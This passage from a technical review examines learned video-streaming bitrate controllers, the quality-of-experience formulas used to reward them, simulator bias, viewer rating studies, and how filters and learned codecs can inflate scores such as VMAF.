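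The tree's first splits use the bitrate of the previous chunk, which makes sense because the formula's smoothness penalty depends on it. Pensieve also rarely chose 1,200 or 2,850 kbps, which is harder to justify because both are in the middle of the bitrate ladder. A slow network may force a controller to avoid the highest bitrate, but it doesn't explain why the controller would skip a middle one and use those on either side.

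Meng and colleagues then played a longer video over a constant 3,000 kbps link, which leaves roughly 2,850 kbps for the video. The obvious policy is to stay at 2,850 kbps, and a buffer-based rule, a speed-based rule and RobustMPC all settled at that bitrate. Pensieve chose it for only 0.4% of the chunks and otherwise switched back and forth between 1,850 and 4,300 kbps.

The linear formula does not reward this. To use the same capacity, a controller would have to fetch about 59% of the chunks at 1,850 kbps and 41% at 4,300 kbps. The average bitrate would still be 2,850 kbps, so the mixture earns no extra quality points, and each switch subtracts 2.45 points. With one switch every five chunks, the score falls from 2.85 to 2.36 per chunk. Pensieve was therefore losing points under its own reward rather than exploiting it.

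On a 1,300 kbps link, the buffer-based rule again scored higher than Pensieve, with 1.05 points per chunk against 0.98. Despite its odd behavior, Pensieve still beat the speed-based rule (0.90) and RobustMPC (0.80).

Meng and colleagues suspected that the training process led Pensieve to neglect some bitrates. If four of the six bring fairly good rewards early on, training keeps reinforcing those four and eventually abandons the others. The extra term for variety is meant to prevent this, but it didn't here. They also suggested that Pensieve's training might not have included such steady conditions, which would explain its low confidence in its choices on the 3,000 kbps link.

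The linear formula may have made the habit of skipping 2,850 kbps harder to unlearn. The smoothness penalty for a climb in bitrate is the same whether or not the controller stops at a level in between, so skipping that level adds nothing to the penalty. A controller loses points only when staying at 2,850 kbps would have scored higher, which may be uncommon on networks whose speed keeps changing.

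Two fixes support the training explanation. When Meng and colleagues gave the neglected bitrates more weight in the tree's examples, the new tree scored about 1% higher than Pensieve on average. Separately, they fed the previous bitrate directly into the last layer of Pensieve's network and retrained it, which raised the score by 5.1%. Neither change altered the reward, so the gains, though small, show that the original policy was not the best one available under the formula.

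### Proofs and counterexamples

Watching a controller in sample sessions can miss rare failures. In *Cracking Open the Black Box*, Dethise (2019) systematically explored the inputs of a learned video controller and found unwanted or anomalous behaviour. Formal verification goes further by searching a whole range of inputs at once. An engineer writes a requirement, such as "with a nearly full buffer and fast recent downloads, do not choose the lowest bitrate". A solver then searches that range for an input that makes the network break the requirement, and returns either a counterexample or a proof that none exists.

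*Verifying Deep-RL-Driven Systems* (Kazak, Barrett and colleagues, 2019) applied this method to learned controllers for video streaming, cloud computing and internet congestion, and found scenarios where they behaved undesirably. *Verifying Learning-Augmented Systems* (Eliyahu, Kazak and colleagues, 2021) used a later tool to prove that learned systems met some natural requirements and to find cases where they broke other basic ones.

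A controller may break a requirement because training failed or because the formula gives more points for breaking it. The second can happen because the requirement comes from an engineer's judgement, not from the formula. Under the high-definition reward, for example, a rule against fetching the lowest-quality video on a link that could carry better would forbid the saving-up strategy that earns the most points. To find the cause, an engineer would have to compare the long-run scores of the forbidden and permitted choices. The requirement conflicts with the formula if the forbidden choice scores higher, and training has failed if it scores lower. The counterexample may also combine inputs that never occur together in real playback.

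CrystalBox, a tool by Patel, Abdu Jyothi and Narodytska, splits the reward expected after a controller's choice into the separate parts of the formula. An engineer could then see, for instance, that a controller stays at a low bitrate because of the stalls predicted at a higher one. If such stalls are rare in real sessions, the simulator may be inaccurate.

### A simulator fault that looks like a bad reward

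Pensieve's simulator replays recorded download speeds as if they would have been the same whatever bitrate the controller chose. This is often untrue of real connections, because measured speeds tend to be lower for small chunks than for large ones. The effect is stronger on connections with long delays, which take longer to reach full speed. In 2017, Mao and colleagues pointed out that a server setting could avoid much of this problem. They also found that Pensieve learned good policies in an imperfect simulator if its training covered enough different networks.

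In *CausalSim*, Alomar, Hamadanian and colleagues (2022) measured the error that comes from replaying one controller's logs to simulate another. They used more than 230,000 Puffer sessions from 2020 and 2021, each randomly assigned one of five controllers. Random assignment should give every controller the same mix of connections, yet the recorded speeds differed between controllers. In the replays, the simulated buffer levels were closer to those of the controller that had made the logs than to those of the controller being simulated.

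Suppose a cautious controller fetches small chunks and logs a throughput of 3 Mbps, although a large chunk would have arrived at 5 Mbps. In a simulator that replays this log, a new controller with 5 seconds in its buffer requests a four-second chunk encoded at 4.3 Mbps. At 3 Mbps the download takes 5.7 seconds, so the simulator counts a 0.7-second stall and subtracts about 3 points. On the real connection, the chunk would have arrived in 3.4 seconds without a stall. A controller trained on many such logs learns to avoid high bitrates. Its designer might conclude that the formula penalises stalls too heavily and lower that weight, although the problem is the throughput recorded in the logs.

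CausalSim estimates the hidden state of the connection from the logs. One neural network computes the estimate from the chosen bitrate and the recorded speed, and a second uses the estimate to predict which controller made the recording. The first network is trained to make the second's predictions fail. If the estimate contains no information about the controller, it should describe only the connection, and a third network can use it to predict what would have happened at another bitrate. The method needs data from a randomised experiment, which many researchers don't have.

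For controllers left out of the training data, CausalSim predicted the share of time spent stalled with errors of 2% to 28%, compared with 49% to 68% for a standard replay simulator.

Retuning BOLA, the buffer-based controller, with a better simulator reduced stalling for live viewers much more than changing its quality measure did. On slower connections, one version of BOLA had spent 82% more time stalled than a simpler buffer rule. Puffer's team and BOLA's designers believed that its quality measure, SSIM in decibels, didn't suit the controller. They ran a second version with a different quality scale, but it reduced stalling by only 12.8%. Alomar and colleagues kept the original measure and used CausalSim to search for better settings of the controller's two parameters. The standard simulator predicted that the retuned version would stall 34% more than the simple rule. In live streaming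 it stalled about 30% less, with similar picture quality, although the margins of error for quality were wide.

That experiment used a hand-written controller, but Alomar and colleagues tested learned ones in an artificial environment where they knew the true network behaviour. They trained controllers on the same linear formula in different simulators, using recordings made by MPC, which tended to choose low bitrates. Controllers trained in the standard simulators avoided high bitrates. Those trained in CausalSim or in the true environment achieved about 200 kbps more, after subtracting the smoothness penalty. The CausalSim controllers also stalled for 5.9 more seconds per hour. With four-second chunks and Pensieve's linear weights, the extra bitrate adds about 180 points an hour and the extra stalling subtracts about 25. The policies that avoided high bitrates therefore did poorly even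 on the formula they were trained to maximise, and the bias against high bitrates was strongest on connections with long delays.

### Contests instead of a weighted sum

Even with better training and better simulators, someone still has to choose the formula's weights. Zwei, a training method that Huang and colleagues proposed in 2020, doesn't use weights. It simulates several sessions from the same starting point, compares them in pairs, and uses a stated requirement to pick the winner of each pair. Training then makes the controller more likely to repeat the choices that win more often. Huang and colleagues argued that a weighted sum describes the real requirement poorly, so a controller can raise its score while violating what its designers intended.

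Suppose sessions are ranked by least stalling, and bitrate decides only when stalling is equal. In the earlier comparison, the steady session at 1.85 Mbps now beats the one at 4.3 Mbps with a 2.5-second stall, although the linear formula scored the second session higher. This ranking doesn't require anyone to choose how many points to deduct per second of stalling, and the result doesn't depend on chunk length.

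The exchange rate has not disappeared, however. Under this rule, an uninterrupted session at 300 kbps beats one at 4.3 Mbps with a stall of a tenth of a second, so no improvement in the picture can justify even the briefest stall. A designer could soften the rule by ignoring differences in stalling of up to half a second, but then the contests can go round in a circle. Take these sessions:

| Session | Stalling | Bitrate |
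|---|---|---|
| A | none | 1,200 kbps |
| B | 0.4 s | 1,850 kbps |
| C | 0.8 s | 2,850 kbps |

B beats A and C beats B on bitrate, but A beats C because the difference in stalling exceeds half a second. No scoring formula could reproduce these results, and which session wins most often depends on which others it is compared with. Zwei suits a service that can state a firm requirement, such as a limit on stalling, but it doesn't show whether viewers share that requirement.

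### Learned controllers in 2025

Recent work has kept the weighted sum as the reward and mostly improved the training. SABR, a 2025 controller by Luo and colleagues, is trained in two stages. It first learns to imitate a planner that looks five chunks ahead, by making the planner's choice more likely relative to a randomly picked alternative. It is then trained by reinforcement learning on the weighted sum. The two stages are meant to keep training stable when the recordings cover very different networks.

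Luo and colleagues ranked eight controllers by their formula scores on eleven collections of recordings. The table gives the average ranks of six of them, where 1 is best:

| Controller | Tests on the old ladder | Tests on the faster ladder | Networks left out of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SABR | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| RobustMPC | 3.4 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| Comyco | 4.8 | 2.0 | 3.7 |
| Pensieve | 3.8 | 5.0 | 4.7 |
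| NetLLM | 4.6 | 6.7 | 5.3 |
| Buffer-based rule | 7.2 | 5.0 | 4.3 |

RobustMPC ranks above Pensieve in every column. In 2017, Pensieve beat RobustMPC by 15.5% on broadband recordings, but here RobustMPC leads by about 6% with the same video and reward, on a collection that draws on the same public sources. However, Luo and colleagues trained Pensieve on a much wider range of networks and averaged ten separately trained copies, and they argue that training on such varied networks is less stable. Their results still weaken the claim that reinforcement learning reliably beats planning on this formula, although Pensieve kept its lead on some collections, including recordings from high-speed trains.

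A learned controller can also fail on recordings where others do well. Comyco, a 2019 controller that imitates a planner, came second to SABR on one collection of broadband recordings. But on Puffer recordings from 2021, its total score was −4.09, meaning that penalties outweighed its quality points, while Pensieve scored 38.94 and SABR 36.05. QUETRA, a hand-written rule based on the mathematics of queues, scored highest on the Puffer recordings, at 42.48. All the controllers were scored with the same formula, so these gaps reflect how each one works and what it learned.

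NetLLM, from 2024, adapts an existing language model to act as the controller by training a small set of additional parameters on recorded decisions and their rewards. It ranked below Pensieve in all three columns, though it placed second on two collections. The language model has broad knowledge from text, but it still learns to earn the same points for bitrate and avoid the same penalties.

SABR's simulator follows Pensieve's design, so it also assumes that the chosen bitrate doesn't affect network speed. Two of the five collections for the old ladder come from Puffer, where Alomar and colleagues had shown that recorded speeds depend on the controller used during the recording. A controller that chooses larger chunks than the original one may therefore score too low in these tests, and a more cautious one too high. Some of the smaller differences in rank could change on live connections,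 even with the same formula.

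## Do viewers' ratings agree with the formulas and the controllers trained on them?

Duanmu, Liu and colleagues asked viewers to rate 1,350 streamed clips for *Assessing the Quality-of-Experience of Adaptive Bitrate Video Streaming* (2020), the largest study of its kind up to then. They published the ratings as WaterlooSQoE-IV, which Peroni and Gorinsky later used to compare controllers. Duanmu and colleagues used the ratings to test how well 11 formulas predicted viewers' opinions, and whether controllers that maximise a formula pleased viewers more than simpler controllers did.

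### Making and rating the clips

The clips came from five 32-second videos: slides, a video game, a computer-animated film, a nature scene and sport. Duanmu and colleagues compressed each video with two encoders, H.264 and the newer HEVC (H.265), at 13 bitrates from 235 kbps to 16.8 Mbps. Five controllers then streamed the videos under nine sets of recorded network conditions to players set up for a phone, a high-definition monitor and a 4K television. Every combination produced one clip, for a total of 1,350. All the controllers started at the same quality, and the researchers cut the initial wait and the first chunk, so the study doesn't cover start-up.

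The 97 viewers were aged 18 to 38. Each used one device and spent about five and a half hours on the study over eleven sessions. After every clip, they gave a single rating on a 100-point scale. In a pilot, people had lost interest and paid attention only to the first few chunks, so in the main study viewers also had to press a key whenever playback stalled. Duanmu and colleagues discarded ratings of clips in which the viewer missed a stall. They also excluded viewers who did badly on the key task or whose ratings were outliers, which left 92.

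Viewers tend to round their ratings on a 100-point scale, so the ratings are less precise than they look. Peroni and Gorinsky found in 2024 that people watching on the monitor had chosen exactly 50 for more than 6% of their ratings and had favoured multiples of five. Averaging over about 30 people per device smooths out much of this rounding.

### Eleven formulas against the ratings

Duanmu and colleagues measured agreement in two main ways. Linear correlation shows how closely the points fall along a straight line when formula scores are plotted against ratings. Rank correlation compares only the order of the scores with the order of the ratings. Both run from −1 to 1, where 0 means no relationship of that kind and 1 means perfect agreement.

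Suppose four clips play steadily at 1, 2, 4 and 16 Mbps, and viewers rate them 20, 50, 70 and 75. The linear formula scores them 1, 2, 4 and 16. Both put the clips in the same order, so the rank correlation is 1. The linear correlation is only 0.70, because the last step up accounts for 12 of the 15 points between the formula's lowest and highest scores, but only 5 of the 55 points between the viewers' lowest and highest ratings. Using the logarithm of the bitrate raises the linear correlation to 0.89.

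The table gives the results for the 1,350 clips. Duanmu and colleagues had refitted every model except P.1203 to two earlier collections of ratings, so the weights in MPC's formula differ from those its designers published.

| Model | Linear correlation | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Stalls only, linear penalty | 0.046 | 0.056 |
| Stalls only, exponential penalty | 0.147 | 0.082 |
| Compression setting and stalls | 0.166 | 0.219 |
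| Bitrate and stalls | 0.282 | 0.468 |
| MPC's formula (bitrate, stalls, quality changes) | 0.323 | 0.541 |
| P.1203 | 0.636 | 0.668 |
| VideoATLAS, a machine-learning model | 0.675 | 0.670 |
| Nearly MPC's formula, with a picture-quality score | 0.682 | 0.692 |
| BOLA's formula (logarithm of bitrate) | 0.685 | 0.662 |
| SQI | 0.717 | 0.690 |
| KSQI | 0.720 | 0.699 |

A straight-line fit to the scores from MPC's formula, which is also Pensieve's reward, accounts for about 10% of the variation in viewers' ratings (the square of the linear correlation). For KSQI the figure is 52%. The two models that count only stalls explain almost none of the variation. Viewers did mind stalls, but picture quality evidently mattered more because the clips ranged from a blurred 235 kbps to 4K.

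Duanmu and colleagues conclude that bitrate is a poor measure of what viewers see, and they recommend picture-quality scores instead. But in their own table, BOLA's formula, which uses the logarithm of bitrate, does about as well as the version with a picture-quality score. MPC's formula may therefore do poorly on this collection largely because it counts every extra megabit per second equally, on a bitrate ladder that rises to 16.8 Mbps.

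An experiment from the year before, in which Duanmu, Liu and colleagues tried different quality measures in KSQI, supports this (*A Knowledge-Driven Quality-of-Experience Model for Adaptive Streaming Videos*, 2019). Using the logarithm of bitrate gave a linear correlation of 0.738 with the WaterlooSQoE-IV ratings, slightly above the 0.720 from VMAF, the picture-quality score that KSQI normally uses. On another collection, LIVE-NFLX-II, VMAF gave a much higher correlation, 0.905 against 0.715. The clips there used bitrates adapted to each video, so picture quality could be quite different at the same bitrate.

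The ranking of formulas also changes between collections. On WaterlooSQoE-III, an earlier set of 450 clips, MPC's formula beat the version with a picture-quality score by 0.722 to 0.625, and BOLA's formula beat KSQI by 0.809 to 0.794. KSQI still has the best average over four collections, so results from one collection are not enough to choose a formula.

A formula could achieve a correlation well above 0.7. Individual viewers' ratings had an average rank correlation of 0.67 with the mean opinion scores, so KSQI predicted those scores about as well as a single viewer did. The average of 30 people's ratings is much less noisy than one person's, which leaves a good deal of real variation for a better formula to capture.

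### How P.1203 and KSQI are built

P.1203 is an international standard for monitoring streaming services. ITU's *Parametric bitstream-based quality assessment of progressive download and adaptive audiovisual streaming services* (2017) describes its three modules. One estimates picture quality for each second of video, and another does the same for sound. The third combines those estimates with the start-up delay and the stalls into a session score from 1 to 5. Its simplest mode needs only facts such as the codec, bitrate and resolution. The most detailed mode reads the whole compressed stream.

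The combining step relies partly on a random forest, which averages the answers of many decision trees. The forest can represent relationships that a weighted sum cannot, such as a stall mattering more in one kind of session than another, but it needs more data. Developers trained and selected the model on 1,064 clips, each one to five minutes long, for which people had given more than 25,000 ratings, according to Robitza, Ramachandra Rao and colleagues (2020), in *ITU-T Standardized Bitstream-based Video Quality Models*.

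On those clips, ITU reports a linear correlation of 0.81 for the simplest mode and 0.89 for the most detailed. It calls these figures slightly optimistic because the final model was trained on all the same ratings. The correlation fell to 0.636 on the Waterloo clips, but the comparison was hardly fair. Duanmu and colleagues used the simplest mode, and half their clips were in HEVC, a format the standard says the model should not be used for. The top three rungs of their ladder also exceed 1080p, the resolution for which ITU validated the model.

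KSQI takes a middle course between a fixed formula and a freely trained model. The score of chunk t is

$$Q_t = P_t + S(P_{t-1}, \tau_t) + A(P_{t-1}, \Delta P_t)$$

where P is picture quality on VMAF's scale from 0 to 100, τ is the length of a stall in seconds and ΔP is the change in quality since the previous chunk. A session's score is the average over its chunks. The terms are still added, but S and A have no set shape. Each is a grid of 11 by 11 numbers: the grid for stalls, for instance, has an entry for a three-second stall after a chunk of quality 80. Duanmu and colleagues fitted the numbers to ratings, with a penalty for abrupt jumps between neighbouring entries.

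With so few ratings, an unconstrained fit could produce absurd entries, so the fit was limited by rules taken from earlier experiments. A longer stall must lower the score at least as much as a shorter one. A stall must lower it more after a sharp picture than after a blurred one, and two short stalls must lower it at least as much as one stall of the same total length. A drop in quality must lower the score, and a rise must increase it.

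Rewarding rises in quality means a controller could lower the quality on purpose and then collect points for restoring it. Another rule therefore caps the reward for a rise at the penalty for a fall of the same size. This doesn't rule out a net gain on the change term from one large fall followed by several small rises, though the controller would still lose picture-quality points while the quality was lower.

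KSQI's rules improved its predictions of viewers' ratings, but most of the gain came from the simplest ones. Without any rules, its linear correlation with the ratings in WaterlooSQoE-IV was 0.681. Requiring only that the stall penalty never shrink as stalls get longer, and that it be zero when there is no stall, raised the correlation to 0.718. Adding the rules about rises and falls in quality raised it only to 0.720. Either the ratings already implied those additional rules or the rules made little difference to prediction.

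### Which controllers viewers preferred

In the second test, Duanmu and colleagues compared the controllers by the ratings their clips received. They had first tuned the four adjustable controllers on a separate set of 250 videos and 3,040 recorded networks.

| Controller | How it chooses | Rated significantly above |
|---|---|---|
| RDOS | Learned policy, rewarded by KSQI minus a small charge for bitrate | All the others |
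| Rate-based rule | Highest bitrate below the average speed of the last five chunks | Buffer-based rule, Pensieve |
| FastMPC | MPC's plan on the linear formula, looked up in a stored table | Buffer-based rule, Pensieve |
| Buffer-based rule | Higher bitrate as the buffer fills | Pensieve |
| Pensieve | Learned policy, rewarded by the linear formula | None |

Pensieve, the controller trained most heavily on the linear formula, came last in this 2020 test, behind a rate-based rule that needs no formula. RDOS averaged about 10% above the rate-based rule and 30% above Pensieve. The 2025 comparison by Luo and colleagues, done only in simulation, also ranked a planning controller (another version of MPC) above Pensieve, even on the linear formula.

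Duanmu and colleagues' results only partly support their conclusion that a better model of viewers' experience matters more for controllers than better optimisation or better forecasts of network speed. FastMPC and Pensieve pursue the same objective, yet viewers preferred FastMPC, so the formula can't fully explain Pensieve's low ratings. If RDOS's average rating is set to 100, the rate-based rule is at about 91 and Pensieve at 77. FastMPC was statistically indistinguishable from the rate-based rule. If FastMPC is also put at 91, better optimisation of the old formula would make up very roughly 14 of the 23 points between Pensieve and RDOS.

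But the two causes are hard to separate. According to Duanmu's doctoral thesis, *Adaptive Streaming* (2021), the RDOS that viewers saw was essentially Pensieve with a different reward, so the same kind of learner came last with Pensieve's linear formula and first with RDOS's reward. The linear formula may be harder to learn from as well as further from viewers' tastes. RDOS may also have had better information, since versions of it in the thesis's simulations received the picture quality of upcoming chunks and Pensieve did not.

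RDOS gained most on slow connections. It started at a low bitrate, climbed gradually and settled at a middle level, while the other controllers either stayed low or jumped up and down. The thesis describes a similar contrast in simulations, where FastMPC and Pensieve usually stayed at the lowest bitrate on poor networks even when a temporary rise was possible, because the smoothness penalty means that such a rise improves the score only if it lasts more than two chunks. On three steadier networks, the rate-based rule and FastMPC did at least as well as RDOS.

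Pensieve does better when data use is considered. Duanmu also estimated how much bitrate each controller needed to earn the same rating as another, over the range of ratings both reached. Pensieve needed about 24% less than the rate-based rule and came second to RDOS, which needed 6% less than Pensieve. A service that pays for bandwidth could reasonably rank the five controllers differently than viewers did.

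### Taking the optimiser out of the comparison

The 2019 paper on KSQI tests the formulas as goals more cleanly. It pairs each of 12 30-second videos with a recording of mobile network speed, then calculates the best possible sequence of bitrates under each of four formulas: MPC's, BOLA's, the version with a picture-quality score, and KSQI. The calculation uses the network's entire future speed, which no real controller could know. Any difference between the resulting clips therefore came from the formulas, not from bad forecasts or bad training.

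Ten people then watched the clips in pairs, side by side, and chose the better one each time. They generally preferred KSQI's clips. This is the strongest evidence here that the linear formula rewards the wrong thing, because even the clips that were optimal under it lost. But the evidence comes from only ten people and 48 clips, and people rarely watch video side by side.

The researchers who ran all these tests also developed KSQI and RDOS. They fitted KSQI to ratings from their own laboratory, trained RDOS on KSQI and then collected the ratings in which both came first. Nothing suggests that they favoured their own entries, but a formula fitted to one laboratory's ratings may reflect its choice of clips and how it asked viewers to rate them. An independent replication would be stronger evidence than a larger study by the same group.

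### Where the linear formula's assumptions failed

The linear formula subtracts the same amount for every second of stalling, but viewers' ratings did not fall at a constant rate. Among clips with similar, fairly steady picture quality, ratings fell as stalls lengthened to about two seconds, levelled off, then fell faster again from about six seconds. Duanmu and colleagues attribute the flat part to duration neglect, a tendency to judge a long disturbance with little regard for how long it lasted. They suggest that people lost patience after six seconds. An exponential curve like IQX could describe the levelling off but not the second decline.

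Pensieve's formula subtracts 4.3 points for each second of stalling, so lengthening a stall from two seconds to six subtracts another 17.2 points, as many as four chunks at 4.3 Mbps add. A controller would give up a lot of picture quality to avoid those four extra seconds, although they affected viewers' ratings much less than the first two.

The formula also treats rises and falls in quality alike. Ratings did not drop steadily as quality varied more, and the clips with the largest variation contained about 25% more upward changes than the rest. Duanmu and colleagues infer that viewers prefer upward changes. This is plausible but indirect, since they did not show viewers the same clip with its changes reversed.

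Behaviour gives less reason to think viewers welcome rises in quality. In the Kuaishou viewing logs from 2025, Jia and colleagues found more exits after quality changed in either direction. Falls were only slightly worse than rises, and the main difference was between sessions with and without changes. Poor connections, where quality changes are more common, may account for some of those exits. People may also like a rise when they rate a whole clip but find the change distracting as it happens.

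Memory is one reason a rise in quality could improve a rating given afterwards. Duanmu and colleagues compared, for each viewer, clips with a poor first chunk and clips with a poor last chunk, at about the same average quality. Roughly 60% of viewers gave more weight to the end. Others gave more weight to the beginning, and some showed no clear difference. The linear formula ignores order, so it is wrong for most of these viewers, though not all in the same direction.

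How much a higher bitrate helped depended on the video. The sport video looked very poor at low bitrates and fairly good at 7 Mbps, whereas the nature video looked decent at low bitrates and improved little at higher ones. Viewers also penalized stalls more in videos with a lot of motion and a continuous story. Each type of content was represented by only one video, so these patterns may not hold for sport or nature films in general.

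The effects of stalls and quality changes also depended on the device. A stall lowered ratings about 10% more on the phone than on the monitor, and 18% more than on the television. Changes in quality had very little effect on ratings on the television, which viewers watched from four metres away. However, different people used each device, so differences between the groups could explain part of the contrast.

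Surprisingly, viewers rated HEVC clips about the same as H.264 clips, even though HEVC normally gives a better picture for the same number of bits. The averages were 65 and 66 points, which is not a significant difference. HEVC's chunks varied about 12% more in size within the same rung, and controllers that didn't know the sizes in advance ran into more stalls, which offset the sharper picture.

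### How much viewers differ

Viewers disagree a good deal, which averages don't show. Average ratings from the most and least tolerant tenths of viewers differed by about 20%. A constant difference like that need not affect a controller, and matters less than differences in preference, because someone who rates everything low may still prefer the same clips as other viewers.

Duanmu and colleagues calculated how far each person's ratings dropped for stalls of more than a second, for low picture quality, and for changes in quality. They point to one viewer who was 40% more sensitive to picture quality and another who was 50% more sensitive to stalls. Some people strongly disliked both stalls and low quality. About 90% preferred changing quality to constant low quality, and the other 10% preferred the opposite.

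Some of the spread is probably chance. Each comparison could rest on as few as 30 clips per group, and viewers' ratings of the same clip typically varied by about 17 points. If one person's ratings vary as much, chance alone would often shift the result by four or five points. The most extreme of the 92 people will therefore look more unusual than they are. The individual ratings are public, and the designers of Jade, a later controller, used them to fit a reward.

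### What half a minute in a laboratory leaves out

Duanmu says videos in real streaming average 11.7 minutes and explains the 32-second clips as a compromise. Longer clips would have meant fewer videos and networks, and nobody had checked whether the usual rating methods work for them. Short clips are unfair to controllers that accept a poor picture early for a sharper one later. The controller in the earlier example that saves up for high definition shows 48 seconds of poor picture before 40 seconds of sharp picture, so a 32-second clip would end before the picture improved.

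Short clips also can't show whether people get used to a fault or grow tired of it after an hour. The viewers had not chosen the videos and couldn't leave, and having to press a key at every stall may have made them notice stalls more than they would at home. Some of the recorded networks were likely to cause stalls and sudden drops in quality, so we can't infer much from a correlation of 0.7 across these clips about a service like Kuaishou, where stalls are rare.

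Newer rating studies fill some of the gaps. *Subjective and Objective Quality-of-Experience Evaluation Study for Live Video Streaming* (2024) has 1,155 clips from 42 live videos, a much wider range of content than Waterloo's five. *Satellite Streaming Video QoE Prediction* (2024) uses recordings of real satellite connections, in which clips with stalls commonly also had low bitrate or resolution. When faults occur together, a formula can predict ratings well even if it penalizes the wrong one, and a controller that uses the formula to trade one fault for the other will then reduce the wrong fault.

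The rating method can also affect the results. *Comparative Study of Subjective Video Quality Assessment Test Methods in Crowdsourcing* (2025) applied several methods to talking-head videos at 18 combinations of bitrate and resolution, and the methods gave different results. The study tested picture quality but not stalls, so it neither confirms nor overturns the Waterloo findings on stalling. It is still a reason to repeat the 2020 comparison of controllers with a different rating method as well as different viewers.

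## What happens when the picture-quality score itself is optimised?

KSQI, the formula whose clips viewers generally preferred in the 2019 pair test, measures picture quality with VMAF instead of bitrate. Researchers moved to computed scores like VMAF because the same bitrate can look good in one video and poor in another. On some collections, the scores also agree with viewers' ratings better than bitrate does. But anyone who can change the pixels can raise a score calculated from them without necessarily improving the picture.

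### How SSIM and VMAF turn a frame into a number

SSIM, short for structural similarity, compares a compressed frame with the original in three respects, which Ding, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Comparison of Full-Reference Image Quality Models for Optimization of Image Processing Systems*, list as luminance, contrast and structure. For a small patch x of the original and the same patch y of the compressed frame, the usual formula is

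$$\text{SSIM} = \frac{(2\mu_x\mu_y + C_1)(2\sigma_{xy} + C_2)}{(\mu_x^2+\mu_y^2+C_1)(\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2+C_2)}$$

Here μ is a patch's average brightness, σ² is the variance of its brightness and σₓᵧ is the covariance of the two patches. C₁ and C₂ are small constants that keep the division stable. The frame's score is the average over its patches, and a perfect copy scores 1. If compression halves a patch's contrast and changes nothing else, SSIM is 2 × 0.5 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.80, ignoring the constants. Raising the contrast by half also lowers the score, to 2 × 1.5 / (1 + 2.25) = 0.92.

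VMAF (Video Multi-method Assessment Fusion), which Netflix developed with university partners, calculates several features of each frame and combines them by a regression fitted to viewers' mean opinion scores. Zhi Li of Netflix explains the two main features in a memo, *On VMAF’s property in the presence of image enhancement operations* (2020). One is visual information fidelity (VIF), which estimates how much of the original's information reaches the viewer. VMAF calculates it at four levels of detail. For a single patch,

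$$\text{VIF} = \frac{\log_2\!\left(1+\dfrac{g^2 S}{\sigma_V^2+\sigma_N^2}\right)}{\log_2\!\left(1+\dfrac{S}{\sigma_N^2}\right)}$$

where S is the variance of the original's detail, g is how strongly that detail appears in the processed frame, σ_V² is the distortion added and σ_N² is noise in human vision. Compression usually makes g less than 1. If a filter raises the contrast by half, g is 1.5, and with S at 100 times σ_N² and no added distortion, VIF comes to 1.17. The processed patch outscores a perfect copy.

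The other main feature, the detail loss metric (DLM), measures how much of the original's fine detail survives. It normally counts no more detail than the original had, but this limit doesn't apply when it detects a contrast boost, so DLM can also exceed 1. Another feature measures motion. The last step clips the result to between 0 and 100.

The credit for enhancement is deliberate, because well-judged sharpening can please viewers. Li acknowledges that VMAF overestimates quality when engineers overdo it.

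### Raising VMAF with filters

Zvezdakova, Zvezdakov and colleagues (2019), in *Hacking VMAF with Video Color and Contrast Distortion*, applied two common filters to four videos before compressing them to 3 Mbps. Unsharp masking exaggerates edges, and histogram equalisation spreads out brightness values to increase contrast. The researchers searched automatically for filter settings that raised VMAF while hardly changing SSIM. On a time-lapse of a bay, histogram equalisation raised VMAF from 68 to 74 while SSIM fell from 0.88 to 0.86. On a video of a running crowd, unsharp masking produced no gain. The researchers thought the filtered frames looked almost the same as the originals, but they didn't ask any viewers.

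Two years later, in *Hacking VMAF and VMAF NEG*, Siniukov, Antsiferova and colleagues (2021) first tuned a wider set of filters on 618 videos. The most effective, a form of histogram equalisation that works region by region, raised VMAF by a median of 50% and a maximum of 218.8%. These figures overstate the problem, because the videos were uncompressed and already scored close to 100, so nearly all of the gain lies above the level at which VMAF normally clips. But the filters also raised the scores of compressed video, which starts further below 100.

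In the viewer test, 114 people recruited online compared pairs of versions of six videos. The original won 58.3% of its comparisons, although processing had raised VMAF by 46% on average. Viewers ranked one filter above the original, a tone-mapping method that rearranges the range of brightness. A combination of sharpening and gamma correction, which lightens or darkens the midtones, ranked last. Both had raised VMAF by nearly the same amount on average, 37.0 and 34.6. This similarity is a worse result for VMAF than the 218.8% maximum, because it means that a large rise did not show whether viewers would like the result.

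Encoder developers have built such filters into their products. Google added a VMAF mode to libaom, an encoder for the AV1 format, and SVT-AV1, another AV1 encoder, now has one that sharpens the picture before encoding, according to StreamingMeme's *SVT-AV1 adds VMAF tuning without runtime VMAF evaluation*.

### The version with no enhancement gain

Netflix responded in July 2020 with a variant called VMAF NEG, for "no enhancement gain". It caps g at 1 and stops DLM from counting more detail than the original had. In the example above, the cap brings VIF from 1.17 back to 1. Li's memo gives these scores, without clipping, for one frame of a test video:

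| Frame | VMAF | VMAF NEG |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.4 | 97.4 |
| Sharpened | 112.0 | 85.3 |
| Histogram equalised | 144.0 | 78.7 |
| Encoded by libaom | 95.1 | 93.4 |
| Encoded by libaom in its VMAF mode | 104.8 | 87.7 |

With ordinary VMAF, libaom's VMAF mode beats its normal mode by almost 10 points. With NEG it loses by almost 6.

NEG typically scores ordinary compressed video 1 to 3 points lower than VMAF does, and on two collections it agreed with viewers' ratings equally well. Its greater drawback is that it gives no credit for real improvements, such as the tone mapping that viewers liked. Li therefore offered it for comparing encoders, where the aim is to measure compression alone. In June 2026 Netflix released a new version of the score with the enhancement cap on by default, to preserve creative intent, according to thenote.app's *VMAF v1*. Netflix has thus chosen to measure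 fidelity to the picture the film-makers delivered, even where viewers might prefer a more vivid one.

NEG is not fully resistant to preprocessing. Siniukov and colleagues raised it by 5.93% on average, and by up to 23.6%, with sharpening and gamma correction before compression. The cap may allow this because compression pushes g below 1, so sharpening can raise g somewhat before it reaches the cap.

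### Compression trained on a quality score

Filters have only a few settings, but a learned image codec has millions, and training can adjust all of them to improve a picture-quality score. The codec consists of two neural networks, an encoder that compresses a picture and a decoder that rebuilds it.

Chen, Bampis and colleagues (2019), in *ProxIQA*, wanted to train a codec on VMAF, but the original VMAF doesn't supply the gradients that training needs. They trained another network to imitate VMAF and used its output instead. When they kept the imitation fixed, the codec soon produced pictures that the imitation scored far too high. One had a predicted score of 97.74 and a true VMAF of 5.35. VMAF correctly rated that picture as bad, but the imitation got it wrong because it had never been trained on pictures like it.

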